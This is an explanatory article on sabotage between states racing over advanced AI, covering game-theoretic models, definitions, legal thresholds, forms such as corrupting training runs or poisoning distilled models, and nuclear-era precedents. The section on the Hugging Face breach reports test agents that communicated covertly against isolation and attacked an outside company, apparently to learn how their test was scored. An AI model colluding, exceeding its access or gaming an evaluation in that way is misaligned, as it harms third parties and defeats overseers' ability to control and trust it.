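# Sabotage between great powers competing over advanced AI: its meaning, its forms and how to model it

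## The competition and the choices open to a state that fears losing it

Sabotage between states competing over advanced artificial intelligence (AI) is deliberate damage or interference by one state to slow, degrade or stop a rival's AI programme. A government that fears a rival will develop advanced AI first can also speed up its own work, negotiate a limit, or accept second place. The United States and China are the main case, since they lead the field and both have nuclear weapons. The literature is new and relies on game theory, the history of nuclear rivalry and exercises with human players.

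### What the two sides could build, and what it takes

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is AI that matches or exceeds people across most cognitive work. Definitions differ, but most of those in *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (Kreps, Brundage and colleagues, 2025), a collection from the RAND Corporation and the University of Pennsylvania, describe a system that does a general range of valuable tasks at or above human level with some autonomy. Superintelligence is AI far better than people at nearly all cognitive tasks, and for now it is a theoretical possibility. However, the Trump administration uses "super intelligence" where most people say AI. *Trump Claims US Leads In 'Superintelligence', Xi Advocates 'AI For All'* (The Daily Jagran, 2026) reports that Donald Trump told a summit in November 2026 that his country leads the world in superintelligence.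 He was referring to AI that already exists.

Superintelligence might follow AGI quickly, because AI could take over the work of improving AI, with each generation helping to build a better one. Researchers call this feedback loop an intelligence explosion. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung, 2026) says that AI coding agents arguably show its early stages already. It also notes the sceptics' reply that even brilliant ideas must still go through procurement and production before they change an economy.

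Developers make these systems in training runs, which feed a model huge amounts of data and adjust its internal numbers, called weights, until its output improves. A large run keeps many thousands of specialised chips working together for weeks or months. The chips sit in data centres, which supply electricity, cooling and fast connections, and the largest data centres draw as much power as a city. "Compute" is the usual word for the chips and infrastructure together, and American Action Forum's *Beyond Chips* treats access to it as a key determinant of how fast AI advances. The same hardware also runs researchers' experiments and serves the finished model to users, so a shortage hampers research, training and deployment.

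These needs keep the number of serious contenders small and make a programme hard to hide. In *The Manhattan Trap*, Katzke and Futerman (2024) doubt that a state could conceal a superintelligence project from a rival that watches its energy use, supply chains and researchers. A state that gathers everything into one guarded site for secrecy also gives its enemy a single target. The model weights are vulnerable in a different way, because they are a computer file that a thief can copy.

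### The belief in a decisive advantage

States fear coming second because the winner could gain a decisive strategic advantage, a lead so large that no rival could resist it. Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, wrote in 2024 that states with superintelligence "will wield complete dominance over those who don't". Katzke and Futerman, who grant this premise in order to argue against racing, say that military capability would have to jump suddenly, because a slow climb would give rivals time to catch up or intervene. The new system would also have to be able to defeat nuclear retaliation, because a country that can still destroy its enemy's cities can still resist.

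Many analysts dispute that this would happen. The political scientist James Fearon, writing in the Kreps and colleagues collection, argues that AGI will not provide a reliable disarming strike or a perfect missile defence, because nobody can test such a strike in the real world and the defender can use decoys, move its weapons at random, cut its systems off from networks or find other ways to deliver a warhead. Others expect spies to wipe out any lead, or expect AI to spread through economies gradually, as electricity did, so that the inventor gains little over a fast follower. Rendall and colleagues are less sure of the limits. They suggest that people may be no more able to work out whether a superintelligence could disarm a nuclear power than gorillas are to work out how humans could defeat them.

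Fearon's argument is more concrete because he names countermeasures that an attacker would have to beat. The gorilla comparison is hard to refute, but leaders can't use it to judge how worried to be. For sabotage, though, what leaders believe may matter more than what is true. Karl Mueller argues in the same collection that fear of a rival getting close to a disarming strike could set off an attack, even if such a strike is technically unrealistic.

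### The United States and China in late 2026

American models lead Chinese ones by roughly six months, according to estimates from researchers in both countries cited in Mint's *A game-changing move just gave America the edge over China in AI*, a Wall Street Journal story of November 2026. The gap in hardware is far wider. Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI* projects that Huawei, China's main designer of AI chips, will produce less than 4% as much AI compute as the American firm Nvidia in 2026. China stays close partly by using foreign chips. The Institute for Progress, a Washington think tank, estimates that China gets about 24% of its AI compute by renting chips in other countries and about 22% from smuggled chips. Smuggling is hard to measure, and Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) puts the total through 2025 between 290,000 and 1.6 million Nvidia H100 equivalents. The House Homeland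 Security Committee (2026), in a joint report on Chinese models, finds that much of China's apparent progress rests on capabilities extracted from American models. The committee is arguing a case, but the report also acknowledges that Chinese models with near-frontier performance are already widely used across the American economy.

Washington has restricted chip sales to China since October 2022, with many reversals. In late 2025 Trump allowed Nvidia to sell China the H200, a chip one tier below its best. His administration approved shipments of nearly 900,000 advanced chips for Chinese companies between December 2025 and May 2026, according to Reuters' *How China got access to Nvidia's AI chips*. Few orders for the H200 have come in. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent attributes this to China's effort to build its own chips, which he says is "probably many years behind". In mid-November 2026,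 the administration began requiring foreign companies to get an American licence before leasing significant Nvidia computing power to Chinese customers. Companies with existing leases have 90 days to get one or drop the customer. Chinese experts interviewed for *US pressure on Nvidia exposes bid to curb China's tech progress* (2026), an article in the state newspaper Global Times, accuse Washington of stretching the meaning of national security.

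The two governments are also talking. Trump and Xi Jinping met three times between May and November 2026. In September they agreed to set up a channel on AI safety, as CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026) reports. In November, by Bessent's account in AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026), they agreed that no major military operation should start without a human involved. Neither agreement limits how fast anyone develops AI, and Trump told the November summit that he opposes "any form of globalist regulation". It is unclear whether China is racing towards superintelligence. Kyle Chan told a House committee in April 2026 that Chinese policymakers care more about efficient models, wide adoption and AI in the physical world. Rendall and colleagues agree that China does not yet appear determined to race,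 but warn that it may start racing if American talk of a race takes hold.

### Four choices

Katzke and Futerman use a small calculation to help show how a frightened state's choices depend on one another. Suppose Washington is about to build superintelligence and sees a 10% chance of losing control of it, with human survival at stake. If it holds back, it sees a 20% chance that China will build the system, which it considers equally bad whether China loses control or gains dominance. A government that cares only about its own survival will build, because 10% is less than 20%.

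That is the case for racing, and in 2024 a congressional commission on China recommended a programme modelled on the Manhattan Project to reach AGI. But the 10% is not fixed, because a race takes time and money away from research on control and gives the rival a reason to attack. Aschenbrenner answers that a healthy lead lets the leader slow down when safety requires it. Katzke and Futerman reply persuasively that China will refrain from attacking an American project only if it thinks it may still win, and that in a race that close, the leader would not have enough of a lead to slow down.

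A state that accepts second place must either tolerate the 20% or decide that the figure is too high. This can be a reasonable choice. If Fearon is right, nuclear weapons protect the runner-up from conquest, and if AI spreads gradually, a country can do well by adopting it quickly. The priorities Chan describes would suit a government that thinks this way, but they would also suit one that is simply short of chips.

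A state can instead try to bring the 20% down by agreement. Any such limit needs verification, a way to check that a rival complies without taking its word. Katzke and Futerman are hopeful because they expect a superintelligence project to look quite different from civilian AI. Jane Vaynman and Tristan Volpe, in the Kreps and colleagues collection, are pessimistic because civilian and military AI are often functionally identical, so inspectors would have to examine a state's military and economic secrets. Recent experience supports Vaynman and Volpe. The American rule on rented chips exempts commercial uses, and officials must now decide how to treat Alibaba and ByteDance, which, as Mint notes, build advanced models alongside their commercial businesses.

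The remaining choice is to reduce the 20% by interfering with the rival's programme, by anything from a cyberattack to a strike on data centres. Rendall and colleagues caution that cyberattacks might not work, and that it is hard to imagine a state going to war with a nuclear power over activity that looks harmless. But they add that the United States risked nuclear war over missiles in Cuba, and that a visible intelligence explosion could change the calculation. Some strategists want to use the danger as a deterrent. Their proposal, Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM), holds that the threat of mutual sabotage deters any state from a bid for AI dominance.

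A government can mix these. Washington is building as fast as it can while it restricts China's chips and negotiates with Beijing.

### Games with two players

The calculation above treats China's behaviour as a fixed number. But China is making the same calculation about the United States, and each side's best choice depends on what it expects the other to do. Game theory is the mathematics of such situations. Its basic ideas are easier to see in an example unrelated to AI.

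Two boats fish the same lake. Each can overfish or hold back, which lets the stock recover. Each cell of the table gives the first boat's payoff and then the second's. A payoff is a number that represents how much a player values an outcome.

| | Second boat holds back | Second boat overfishes |
|---|---|---|
| **First boat holds back** | 3, 3 | 0, 4 |
| **First boat overfishes** | 4, 0 | 1, 1 |

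If the second boat holds back, the first earns 4 by overfishing rather than 3. If the second overfishes, the first earns 1 by overfishing rather than 0. Overfishing is therefore a dominant strategy, a choice that is best whatever the other player does. The same is true for the second boat, so both overfish and earn 1, when each would have earned 3 if both had held back. This is a prisoner's dilemma. The outcome is also an equilibrium, a set of choices from which no player gains by changing its own choice alone.

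Now suppose the price of fish drops when the catch is large, so that overfishing beside a restrained neighbour earns 2 instead of 4, and the other payoffs stay the same. Holding back is now the best response to a neighbour who holds back, and overfishing is still the best response to one who overfishes. The game has become a stag hunt, with a good equilibrium in which both boats hold back and a bad one in which both overfish. Which one they reach depends on what each skipper expects the other to do. If the first skipper thinks the other will hold back with probability p, restraint earns 3p on average and overfishing earns 2p + (1 − p), or 1 + p. Restraint earns more when p is above one half.

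The trust players need in a stag hunt depends on how much a player loses by trusting wrongly. If the boat that holds back alone goes bankrupt, with a payoff of −8 instead of 0, restraint earns 3p − 8(1 − p), which beats 1 + p only when p is above 0.9. Both boats still prefer mutual restraint to any other outcome, but each must be far surer than before that the other will hold back.

Players can sustain cooperation even in a prisoner's dilemma if they meet repeatedly and can respond to what happened before. If the game in the original table is repeated, with a chance d after each season that another follows, each boat's crew can hold back until the other cheats and then overfish in every later season. Steady restraint is worth 3/(1 − d) in total. Cheating is worth 4 now and 1 in every later season, or 4 + d/(1 − d). Restraint is worth more when d is above one third. This strategy works only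 if each crew can see what the other caught and another season is likely enough.

Both conditions are doubtful for AI. Without verification, neither state can see what the other has done. A rival that gained a decisive strategic advantage could also end the game, so repetition helps least in the situation leaders fear most.

Katzke and Futerman argue that the race to superintelligence is a stag hunt (they say "trust dilemma"), because war, loss of control and the concentration of power at home make winning the race worse than mutual restraint. Their conclusion depends on that ranking. A government that trusts its engineers to keep control and prefers dominance to mutual restraint is in a prisoner's dilemma. Even in a stag hunt, restraint is risky when misplaced trust is ruinous. In their example, Washington should hold back only if it is more than 90% sure that China will not build superintelligence.

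A model can show which assumptions lead to which choices, and how far a number must move before the choice changes. It can't show what leaders will do, because the modeller picks the payoffs. Leaders may hold quite different ones, or may dismiss superintelligence as science fiction and never consider these choices at all. A government also isn't one player, so a payoff table with a single American player leaves out conflicting policies and disagreements within the administration. In November 2026, the US administration was cutting Chinese firms off from rented Nvidia chips but was still willing to license H200 sales to them, while its Treasury secretary played down his differences with the Commerce secretary over chip policy.

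## What counts as sabotage of a rival's AI programme

Writers on AI use "sabotage" in different ways, so anyone who adds it to a model of the competition has to decide which acts to count. Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025), who proposed Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, apply the word to acts ranging from covertly degrading a training run to physically damaging a data centre. Barnett and Scher (2025), in *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction*, describe a world in which countries take "substantial actions to interfere with advanced AI development". Taken literally, that phrase would cover a missile strike, an export ban and perhaps hiring away a rival's researchers. Karl Mueller, in the collection by Kreps and colleagues, uses "sabotage" more narrowly, as one means of preventive attack alongside missile strikes, cyberattacks and assassinations.

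Four conditions together separate sabotage from the other ways in which states compete over AI:

1. A state, or someone acting for it, carries out the act.
2. The target is the rival's ability to develop or use advanced AI.
3. The aim is to slow, degrade or stop that development or use.
4. The act interferes with something the rival already has or does.

Sabotage can use any means, from a missile to a corrupted file, and a failed attempt still counts. A threat of sabotage is not itself sabotage. In Barnett and Scher's scenario, the threat could keep AI progress slow without anyone touching a rival's computers. The rival has to hear about a threat for it to work, but some covert sabotage works best when it is never discovered.

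### What the conditions leave out

The condition about the actor leaves out criminals, activists and companies that attack their commercial rivals, a possibility Mueller mentions. Such attacks could do as much damage, but no government chose them, so they are poor evidence of how governments decide. Proxies are harder to classify. Under the usual legal test, a group acts for a state if the state instructs, directs or controls it. A government that knows about a gang of hackers and does nothing to stop them has not committed sabotage, although its rival may treat it as if it had.

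Sabotage of a rival's AI programme can target the use of AI as well as its development, because the advantages states fear come from running a system. Mueller lists four advantages that AGI's advocates expect: offensive power that other states can't resist, defences against a large nuclear strike, explosive economic growth, and tools to manipulate an enemy's politics. A state that failed to stop its rival from training a model might still try to stop it from deploying the model. But an attack on a power grid meant to black out a city is not sabotage of AI, even if a data centre also loses power.

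Sabotage differs from accidents and ordinary wartime attacks in its aim. Mueller notes that in a war over Taiwan, either power might hit the other's AI sector to coerce it or to weaken its economy and armed forces. A data centre would then be a target like an oil refinery. If the attacker used the war as an opportunity to keep its rival from reaching AGI, the same strike would be sabotage. Governments often hide their reasons, but their choice of target is some evidence. An attack on a research cluster that plays no part in the fighting is probably meant to slow the rival's AI development. Strikes that stop an army from using AI to aim its weapons are a borderline case. They meet a literal reading of all four conditions, but they have more in common with jamming a radar than with trying to hold back a rival's programme.

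Sabotage requires interference, so outcompeting a rival does not count. A state can pull ahead by building faster, or by outbidding its rival for chips on the open market, without touching anything the rival has. Mueller draws a similar boundary when he defines preventive attack as using armed force or associated means, such as cyberattacks, "rather than tools of normal peaceful ...", though he admits that his definition is loose.

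### Spying, copying and hiring

Espionage differs from sabotage in that a spy benefits from a rival's progress rather than its failure. Mueller suggests that Chinese leaders might be content to let the United States reach AGI first, expecting that China would put the technology to better use. Beijing would then prioritise espionage, and an attack might be counterproductive because it would damage the work China hoped to copy.

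Theft of model weights is espionage in this sense, since the thief takes a copy and the owner's model works as well as before. The owner may still be worse off than after sabotage, because it can restart a corrupted training run but can't recall a stolen file. Theft and sabotage can close the gap between the two sides equally well. But they differ greatly in how they affect the risk of losing control of AI, because theft leaves the world with two advanced programmes, while sabotage slows one of them.

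Victims find it hard to tell spying from sabotage, because an intruder who can copy a file can often alter it too. A company that finds an intruder before any damage occurs may not know which the intruder intended. Barnett and Scher's scenario depends on this overlap. Security at the main AGI projects would have to be strong enough to keep out criminals and terrorists but weak enough for rival states to watch each other's progress and sabotage it.

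A developer can copy a rival's model without a break-in, through a method called distillation. It sends the model a very large number of questions, collects the answers and trains its own model on them. The new model gains some of the rival model's ability at much lower cost. The American accusations of 2026 against Chinese companies, including the House Homeland Security Committee's, are about copying. If they are true, the companies took something valuable, but the American models kept working.

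Distillation could give the country being copied a way to sabotage its rival. If Washington told an American company to give suspected copiers subtly wrong answers, so that any model trained on those answers would fail, the United States would be degrading a model that its rival was building. This would be sabotage even if the copying itself was wrong.

Recruiting a rival's researcher takes her work away from the rival, but she isn't its property, and her new employer usually wants her work more than it wants her old colleagues to struggle. A state would be committing sabotage if it paid her to stay where she was and do bad work, or if it threatened her. Mueller counts physical harm and coercion against people in the AI sector, from researchers to investors, among the possible forms of preventive attack. If a state instead paid a rival's best researchers to retire, its only aim would be to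 slow the rival down, but it wouldn't have damaged anything or forced anyone.

### Export controls

Export controls raise the same difficulty on a far larger scale. A state imposes them, and the American ones target China's ability to develop advanced AI. However officials describe the purpose, a rule that limits the computing power available to Chinese developers can hardly work except by slowing them down. The controls may also achieve more than most sabotage could. They are one reason China is so far behind in hardware.

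Export controls lack the interference that sabotage involves. When Washington refuses to sell a chip, China keeps every chip, factory and researcher it already has and can try to make the missing part itself. A model that tracks only the rival's speed could still treat controls and sabotage as one variable, because a training run suffers equally whether the chips never arrive or somebody breaks them.

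But export controls and covert sabotage differ in ways that matter to a government choosing between them. Controls are public, so the other side knows who imposed them and can bargain over them. Washington can also loosen them at will, as it did when it allowed sales of the H200 chip. A government can deny covert sabotage, but it can't easily bargain it away without admitting to it. The law also treats the two differently. In *Nicaragua v. United States* (1986), the International Court of Justice considered an American trade embargo and cuts in aid and sugar imports, and declined to call them a breach of the ban on intervention.

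Hendrycks and colleagues also distinguish sabotage from chip controls. They place sabotage under deterrence between great powers, and chip controls under nonproliferation, the effort to keep dangerous technology away from rogue actors such as terrorists. This division doesn't fit American policy well, since the main target of the chip controls is a great power.

Sabotage is harder to distinguish from a refusal to supply when a state withdraws something its rival is already using. The American rule on rented chips covers existing leases, so a Chinese developer could lose computing power in the middle of its work. This still looks like a refusal to supply, because the developer never owned the chips and has some warning. If Washington switched off chips that a Chinese company had legally bought and installed, that would be sabotage, even if the company lost the same amount of computing power.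 Selling chips secretly altered to fail would also be sabotage, although the sale would look like trade.

Disabling smuggled chips is a borderline case. If the United States found a way to do this, it would probably call it law enforcement, and Beijing would probably call it an attack.

### How RAND classifies preventive action

RAND's *Riesgos geopolíticos en una carrera hacia la inteligencia artificial general* summarises a paper that classifies strategic responses to an AGI race, focusing on preventive actions that undermine an opponent's AI development. The paper covers cases where a government believes its rival is about to win and cases where the government has already developed AGI and faces challenges to its new dominance, so both the losing and the winning side have a reason to use sabotage.

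The RAND paper draws on earlier shifts in power and the spread of nuclear weapons to identify what might lead a government to attack. Uncertainty about AGI could make the pressure for preventive action especially strong, but it could also discourage leaders from taking great risks when they can't tell how large or how close the danger is.

Mueller's chapter, which RAND also published, divides preventive attacks by what they target. Each kind of target needs a different kind of protection.

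| Target | What it includes | What a defender must guard against |
|---|---|---|
| Hardware and infrastructure | Laboratories, chip foundries, data centres, power supply, factories for products that use AI | Missiles, among other threats |
| Models | The AI software itself | Hackers |
| People | Researchers, investors and others in the AI sector | Assassination, corruption, coercion |

The means range from long-range missiles to psychological warfare. Mueller points out that states have used, or considered using, nearly all of them to stop others from acquiring nuclear weapons. His list is slightly wider than the four conditions allow, because it includes coercive threats. Information warfare would count as sabotage only if it disrupted the programme or was meant to, for instance by frightening off investors.

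He then adds two dimensions, how extreme an attack is and how easily the victim can trace it. More extreme attacks tend to be easier to trace. No state could bomb American AI facilities anonymously, partly because American sensors would detect the attack and partly because so few countries could carry it out. A subtler attack might stay hidden, but it may also achieve less. An attacker therefore has to weigh the damage it wants against the risk of retaliation. Threats of punishment also do little to deter an attacker that expects to remain unknown.

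### The Hugging Face breach

A breach in July 2026 met some of these conditions, though no state was involved. OpenAI was testing the hacking ability of its AI agents, systems that carry out long tasks with little supervision, when many of them broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts models and data for AI developers. METR, which evaluates AI systems, examined the incident in *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration...* (2026). About 1,200 agents that were supposed to be isolated from one another had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files on an unauthorised board, and about 700 of them joined the attack. METR concluded that the agents seemed to be trying mainly to find out how the test was scored, rather than to steal the answers.

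This was not sabotage, because no government ordered it and neither OpenAI nor anyone else was trying to slow a competitor down. The purpose METR describes is closer to spying, although the agents were gathering information about their own test. However, they did interfere with the systems of a company that many AI developers rely on.

The order in which people found things out matters more for states. According to the *OpenAI-Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* (2026), the attack ran from 11 to 13 July. Hugging Face disclosed it on 16 July, and OpenAI did not find until 20 July that its own agents were probably responsible. For about nine days after the attack began, OpenAI could have denied involvement in good faith.

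Suppose the victim had been a Chinese company hosting Chinese models. Its engineers would have found hundreds of coordinated intruders in their systems and traced some of them to an American developer with close ties to Washington. The American government would have truthfully denied involvement, but Beijing would have had little reason to believe it. An accidental attack by a Chinese company on an American one might be worse. Mueller describes China's AI sector as more centrally controlled than America's, so officials in Washington could find it even harder to believe that the attack was an accident.

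The breach was not an isolated event at one company. At the end of July, Anthropic disclosed that its models had breached three real organisations during misconfigured tests dating back to April, as Anadolu Agency reported in *Anthropic says Claude models breached 3 organizations during cybersecurity tests* (2026). A definition based on intent works for explaining why states choose sabotage. But a government whose systems are breached sees the damage long before it can establish intent, and it may retaliate for an accident that it mistakes for sabotage.

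### Three legal thresholds

International law sorts hostile acts between states by their gravity, which affects how the victim may respond. The lowest of the three main thresholds is prohibited intervention, in which one state coerces another over a matter that the other has the right to decide, such as its economic policy. The second is the use of force, which Article 2(4) of the United Nations Charter bans. The third is armed attack, the gravest form of the use of force, which gives the victim a right under Article 51 to fight back in self-defence.

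In the *Nicaragua* judgment, the court ruled that the United States had intervened in Nicaragua by funding rebels and had used force by arming and training them, but it held that supplying weapons to rebels is not in itself an armed attack. The American government rejects this distinction between a use of force and an armed attack, and claims that a right of self-defence can arise against any unlawful use of force. It could therefore believe that it was entitled to answer an act of sabotage with force when many other governments would disagree.

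Cyberattacks are usually judged by comparing their scale and effects with those of physical attacks. The *Tallinn Manual 2.0* (2017), a study by legal experts convened by a NATO-accredited centre in Estonia, takes this approach. An operation that wrecked a data centre's cooling and burned out its chips would probably be a use of force. Whether it was also an armed attack would depend on how serious the damage was, and the experts could not agree on whether even Stuxnet, which physically damaged Iranian centrifuges, was an armed attack.

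Covert sabotage of AI could easily fall below the threshold for a use of force. Suppose someone corrupts a private company's training run, and the company loses months of work but no equipment is damaged. International law would still cover the act even though the company is private, because a country's territory includes the private property on it. But without physical damage or injury, many governments would hesitate to call it a use of force. France, however, does not rule out that a cyberattack without physical effects could be one.

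An act of sabotage might still be prohibited intervention, but that requires coercion, and it is hard to say how a hidden act coerces anyone. Some lawyers answer that a state can coerce another without making a demand, by taking away its power to carry out a choice. This argument would be stronger if the target were a national AI programme than if it were a private company pursuing its own plans. Many governments would also call the act a violation of sovereignty, which doesn't require coercion, but Britain doesn't accept that sovereignty creates a separate rule for cyberattacks.

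An attacker would struggle to justify its actions as self-defence. Mueller notes that preemptive war may be legal but that preventive war usually is not. Training a model is not an imminent attack, however dangerous the finished system might be, so attacking to stop it would be preventive.

If the damage falls short of an armed attack, the victim can take countermeasures. These are normally unlawful steps, short of force, meant to make the responsible state stop. The victim has to identify that state correctly. If the United States took countermeasures against China over a breach caused by a Chinese company's runaway test, those countermeasures could themselves be unlawful, unless the Chinese government had directed the test or knowingly let the attack continue.

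## The forms sabotage could take and what comparable acts have achieved

A government considering sabotage needs to know how much time it would gain and what its rival might do in return. Nobody has good numbers for AI, because there is no public record of a state sabotaging another's frontier AI programme. The best evidence comes from nuclear programmes, which states have attacked by most of the same means since 1942, and from the drone strikes on data centres in the Gulf and Russia in 2026. Even a short delay could matter, because American models are about six months ahead of Chinese ones. If sabotage set the American developers back three months and China kept up its own pace, the lead would halve.

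### Spoiled training runs and corrupted models

In the least violent form of sabotage, a state covertly interferes with a rival's training run so that the model turns out worse than it should, without damaging any equipment. The developer loses the work done since the last copy of the model it still trusts, plus the time it spends finding the cause. Suppose engineers discover on day 60 of a run that somebody has been degrading it since day 10. They have to repeat 50 days of work, but would have lost only two if they had noticed on day 12. The delay depends mostly on how long the sabotage stays hidden, and a developer can limit the delay by testing its models often and keeping old copies.

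The loss could be much larger if nobody notices the sabotage. Training runs often give poor results for innocent reasons, so a team that gets a bad result from a good idea may drop the idea. But the attacker would struggle to find out whether this had happened, so it couldn't plan around the delay.

Corrupted training data can harm every model that a developer trains on it, and a corrupted model can fail long after its release. A developer with clean copies can repair both once it finds the problem, but outsiders may be harmed before then. Many American companies already use Chinese models, so an American operation that corrupted one could hurt American businesses. Such an operation could also make an advanced system less predictable, which would work against the aims of a government that fears people will lose control of AI.

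These operations carry the lowest risk of escalation, at least while they stay hidden. They usually kill nobody. Help Net Security's *AI sovereignty makes data centers strategic targets for cyber operations*, which describes a model from the University of Maryland and Sandia National Laboratory, notes that cyber intrusions also leave less evidence of who acted than physical strikes do. A victim that discovers an intruder may have to distrust months of its own work, because it can't be sure what else the intruder altered.

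### What Stuxnet achieved

The closest precedent is Stuxnet, malware that the United States and Israel built to wreck uranium-enrichment centrifuges at Iran's Natanz plant. They wanted the damage to look like ordinary breakdowns, and for a time it did. *The technopolitics of cybersecurity* (Aanonsen, 2025) draws on the journalist David Sanger's account, in which managers at Natanz blamed human error.

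*Did Stuxnet Take Out 1,000 Centrifuges at the Natanz Enrichment Plant?* (Albright, Brannan and Walrond, 2010) estimates the damage from international inspectors' reports. Iran replaced about 1,000 centrifuges in late 2009 or early 2010, more than a tenth of the 8,692 it had installed at the peak. Stuxnet may not have broken all of them, since up to 10% of these machines failed in a normal year and Iran may have built some of them badly. But 10% of the peak number is about 870, and Natanz seems to have lost more than that within a few months.

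Over roughly the same period, Natanz began producing enriched uranium faster than before. Its output was still far below what the machines' design allowed, so Iran may have missed its own targets. According to Daily Alert's *Iran's Natanz Nuclear Facility Recovered Quickly from Stuxnet Cyberattack* (2011), hundreds of replacement machines arrived even though sanctions barred Iran from buying nuclear equipment. In *Iran's Nuclear Program in 2011*, Albright and Stricker judged that Iran had largely recovered, but that the attack might have delayed the plant's expansion and the arrival of more advanced centrifuges.

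Estimates of how long Stuxnet delayed Iran's nuclear program range from two years to no delay at all. American officials claimed 18 months to two years, according to the Inquiries Journal article *Stuxnet*. A January 2011 analysis from NPEC (2011), a nuclear proliferation think tank, calls the story of a long delay "just a pleasant self-deception". Jones (2011), in *What Cyber Attack?*, cites inspectors' data to show that Iran kept enriching uranium at a steady rate. Barzashka (2013), in *Are Cyber-Weapons Effective?*, finds the evidence of damage inconclusive and suggests that the attack may even have benefited Tehran.

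Part of the disagreement is about what to measure. Those who claim a delay compare Iran's progress with what it would have achieved without Stuxnet, which nobody can observe, while the sceptics look at what Iran produced. Iran's stock of low-enriched uranium grew from 839 kilograms in 2008 to 8,271 in 2013, according to the Cato Institute. That growth doesn't rule out a delay, because the stock might have grown faster without Stuxnet. But a two-year setback is hard to reconcile with output that rose while the machines were breaking. Most plausibly, Stuxnet slowed the plant's expansion in 2010 and barely affected the build-up of enriched uranium.

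The attack also had drawbacks for the attackers. The malware spread to computers in other countries, and Iran is widely thought to have prioritized its own cyber forces afterwards. Iran did not respond militarily, which fits Jason Healey and Robert Jervis's argument that cyber operations can act as a "pressure release" when leaders feel they must do something. The attackers chose Stuxnet partly because Israel was pressing for an air strike.

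Stuxnet took years to prepare, which is a problem for anyone hoping to repeat it against AI. The political scientist Lennart Maschmeyer, whose work Aanonsen reviews, argues that a cyber operation can't have speed, intensity and control all at once. Healey replies that repeated operations against many systems can have a cumulative effect. Maschmeyer's point seems more important in a race where the lead is six months, because the rival might have switched to different hardware and a new training method by the time a tailored operation was ready.

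### Insiders, chip supplies and electricity

An insider can do some of the same damage with less preparation. In 1942 Jomar Brun, chief engineer of a Norwegian plant that supplied Germany's nuclear research, secretly slowed production before he escaped to Britain with details of the plant. A disloyal employee of an AI company might directly set its work back by days or weeks, and by more if nobody traced the fault to her.

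The company's reaction could do more harm than the insider. Investigators would look hardest at staff with foreign ties, who in American laboratories include many researchers born in China. A purge of these staff would hurt innocent people and drive some of them to competitors, perhaps in China. Governments usually respond to such cases with arrests and expulsions, so the risk of escalation is modest unless the attacker has coerced or killed someone.

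Interference with chip supply works more slowly, because the developer keeps the chips it has already installed and the delay affects its next system. A buyer that finds one tampered batch also has to check the others, which may take longer than replacing the tampered ones. Similar acts against nuclear programs had limited effect. In 1979 an explosion in France damaged reactor parts awaiting shipment to Iraq, but France still delivered the reactor. A foreign intelligence service reportedly tampered with imported electrical equipment at a pilot plant in Natanz, and Albright and colleagues describe the damage as limited.

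Suspicion alone can disrupt trade in chips. In July 2025 China's internet regulator summoned Nvidia over alleged back doors in its H20 chip. Nvidia denied that the chip had any. If an American supplier's chips were found to be sabotaged, buyers in every country would have a reason to switch suppliers, and Huawei would gain customers.

A loss of power or cooling stops a data centre at once. If the equipment survives, the developer can resume training from a saved copy and may lose only hours or days, but the delay becomes serious if equipment fails. Zetter makes this distinction in *Sabotage at Iranian Nuclear Plant Was Likely Meant to Permanently Damage Centrifuges*, about a blackout at Natanz in April 2021. Power is easy to restore, but David Albright suspected that the sudden stop had destroyed some centrifuges.

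Homes and hospitals may depend on the same power supply as a data centre. When Ukrainian drones hit a Yandex data centre in Vladimir in October 2026, the strikes also cut power in parts of the city. By morning, crews had restored heating, water and about 80% of the electricity in the affected areas, according to The Free Press Journal's *Drones Strike Third Yandex Data Centre, Disrupts 80+ Services Across Russia*. The data centre's operations remained suspended. An attacker that used hacking instead of drones might conceal its identity, but people would still notice the outage, and deaths in a hospital would put the victim's government under great pressure to respond.

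### Strikes

Physical strikes, which Hendrycks and colleagues put at the top of their escalation ladder, destroy chips. The developer can reload a saved model in another building, but it has to replace the chips it lost. The delay might run from weeks to more than a year, depending on how many chips are destroyed and how many spares the developer can find. A strike would kill people in or near the building, everyone would see it, and the attacker could not undo it.

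An attack on chip factories would do the most lasting damage, because a new advanced factory takes years to build and equip. It would also be the least selective, since Taiwan makes most of the world's most advanced chips, including Nvidia's, and they go into phones, cars and medical equipment as well as data centres. China would also harm itself by attacking those factories, because much of its own AI computing power comes from foreign chips.

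The table compares the forms. The entries are judgements based on the precedents, since nobody has measured most of these effects for AI.

| Form | Possible delay | Visibility | Reversibility | Others hurt | Risk of escalation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Covert degradation of training | Days to months | Low | High, with clean copies | Few | Low while hidden |
| Corrupted data or models | Weeks to months | Low at first | High once found | Users of the data or model | Low to moderate |
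| Insiders | Days to months | Low to moderate | Usually high | Colleagues under suspicion | Low, unless someone is harmed |
| Interference with chip supply | Months, felt later | Moderate | Depends on new supplies | Chipmakers and other buyers | Moderate |
| Loss of power or cooling | Hours to weeks, longer if equipment fails | Obvious outage, perhaps a hidden author | High if equipment survives | People on the same grid | Moderate to high |
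| Strikes on data centres | Weeks to more than a year | Total | Only by rebuilding | Workers, neighbours, cloud customers | Very high |
| Strikes on chip factories | Years | Total | Only by rebuilding | Much of the world economy | Very high |

### Heavy water and Osirak

The Allied campaign against Norwegian heavy water came closer than most sabotage campaigns to stopping a programme. German physicists wanted heavy water for a reactor, and the Vemork plant in Norway was their only large source. In February 1943 Norwegian commandos destroyed the plant's heavy-water cells and about 500 kilograms of heavy water without killing anyone. The Germans were producing again within months. American bombers attacked in November, killing about 20 Norwegian civilians. The raid did little damage to the cells, but it persuaded the Germans to give up on the plant and ship the remaining heavy water to Germany.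 In February 1944 saboteurs sank the ferry carrying it, killing 18 people, most of them Norwegian.

Germany never completed a working reactor. Kurt Diebner, one of the leaders of its nuclear research, later blamed the loss of Norwegian heavy water. The sabotage worked because the Germans had rejected graphite, which could have replaced heavy water, and so depended on one material from one plant. It still took the Allies three attacks over the course of a year. The German programme was also weaker than they feared, since German officials had decided in 1942 not to attempt a bomb on an industrial scale. Given what they knew, the Allies were probably right to attack, but they could not have measured what they gained.

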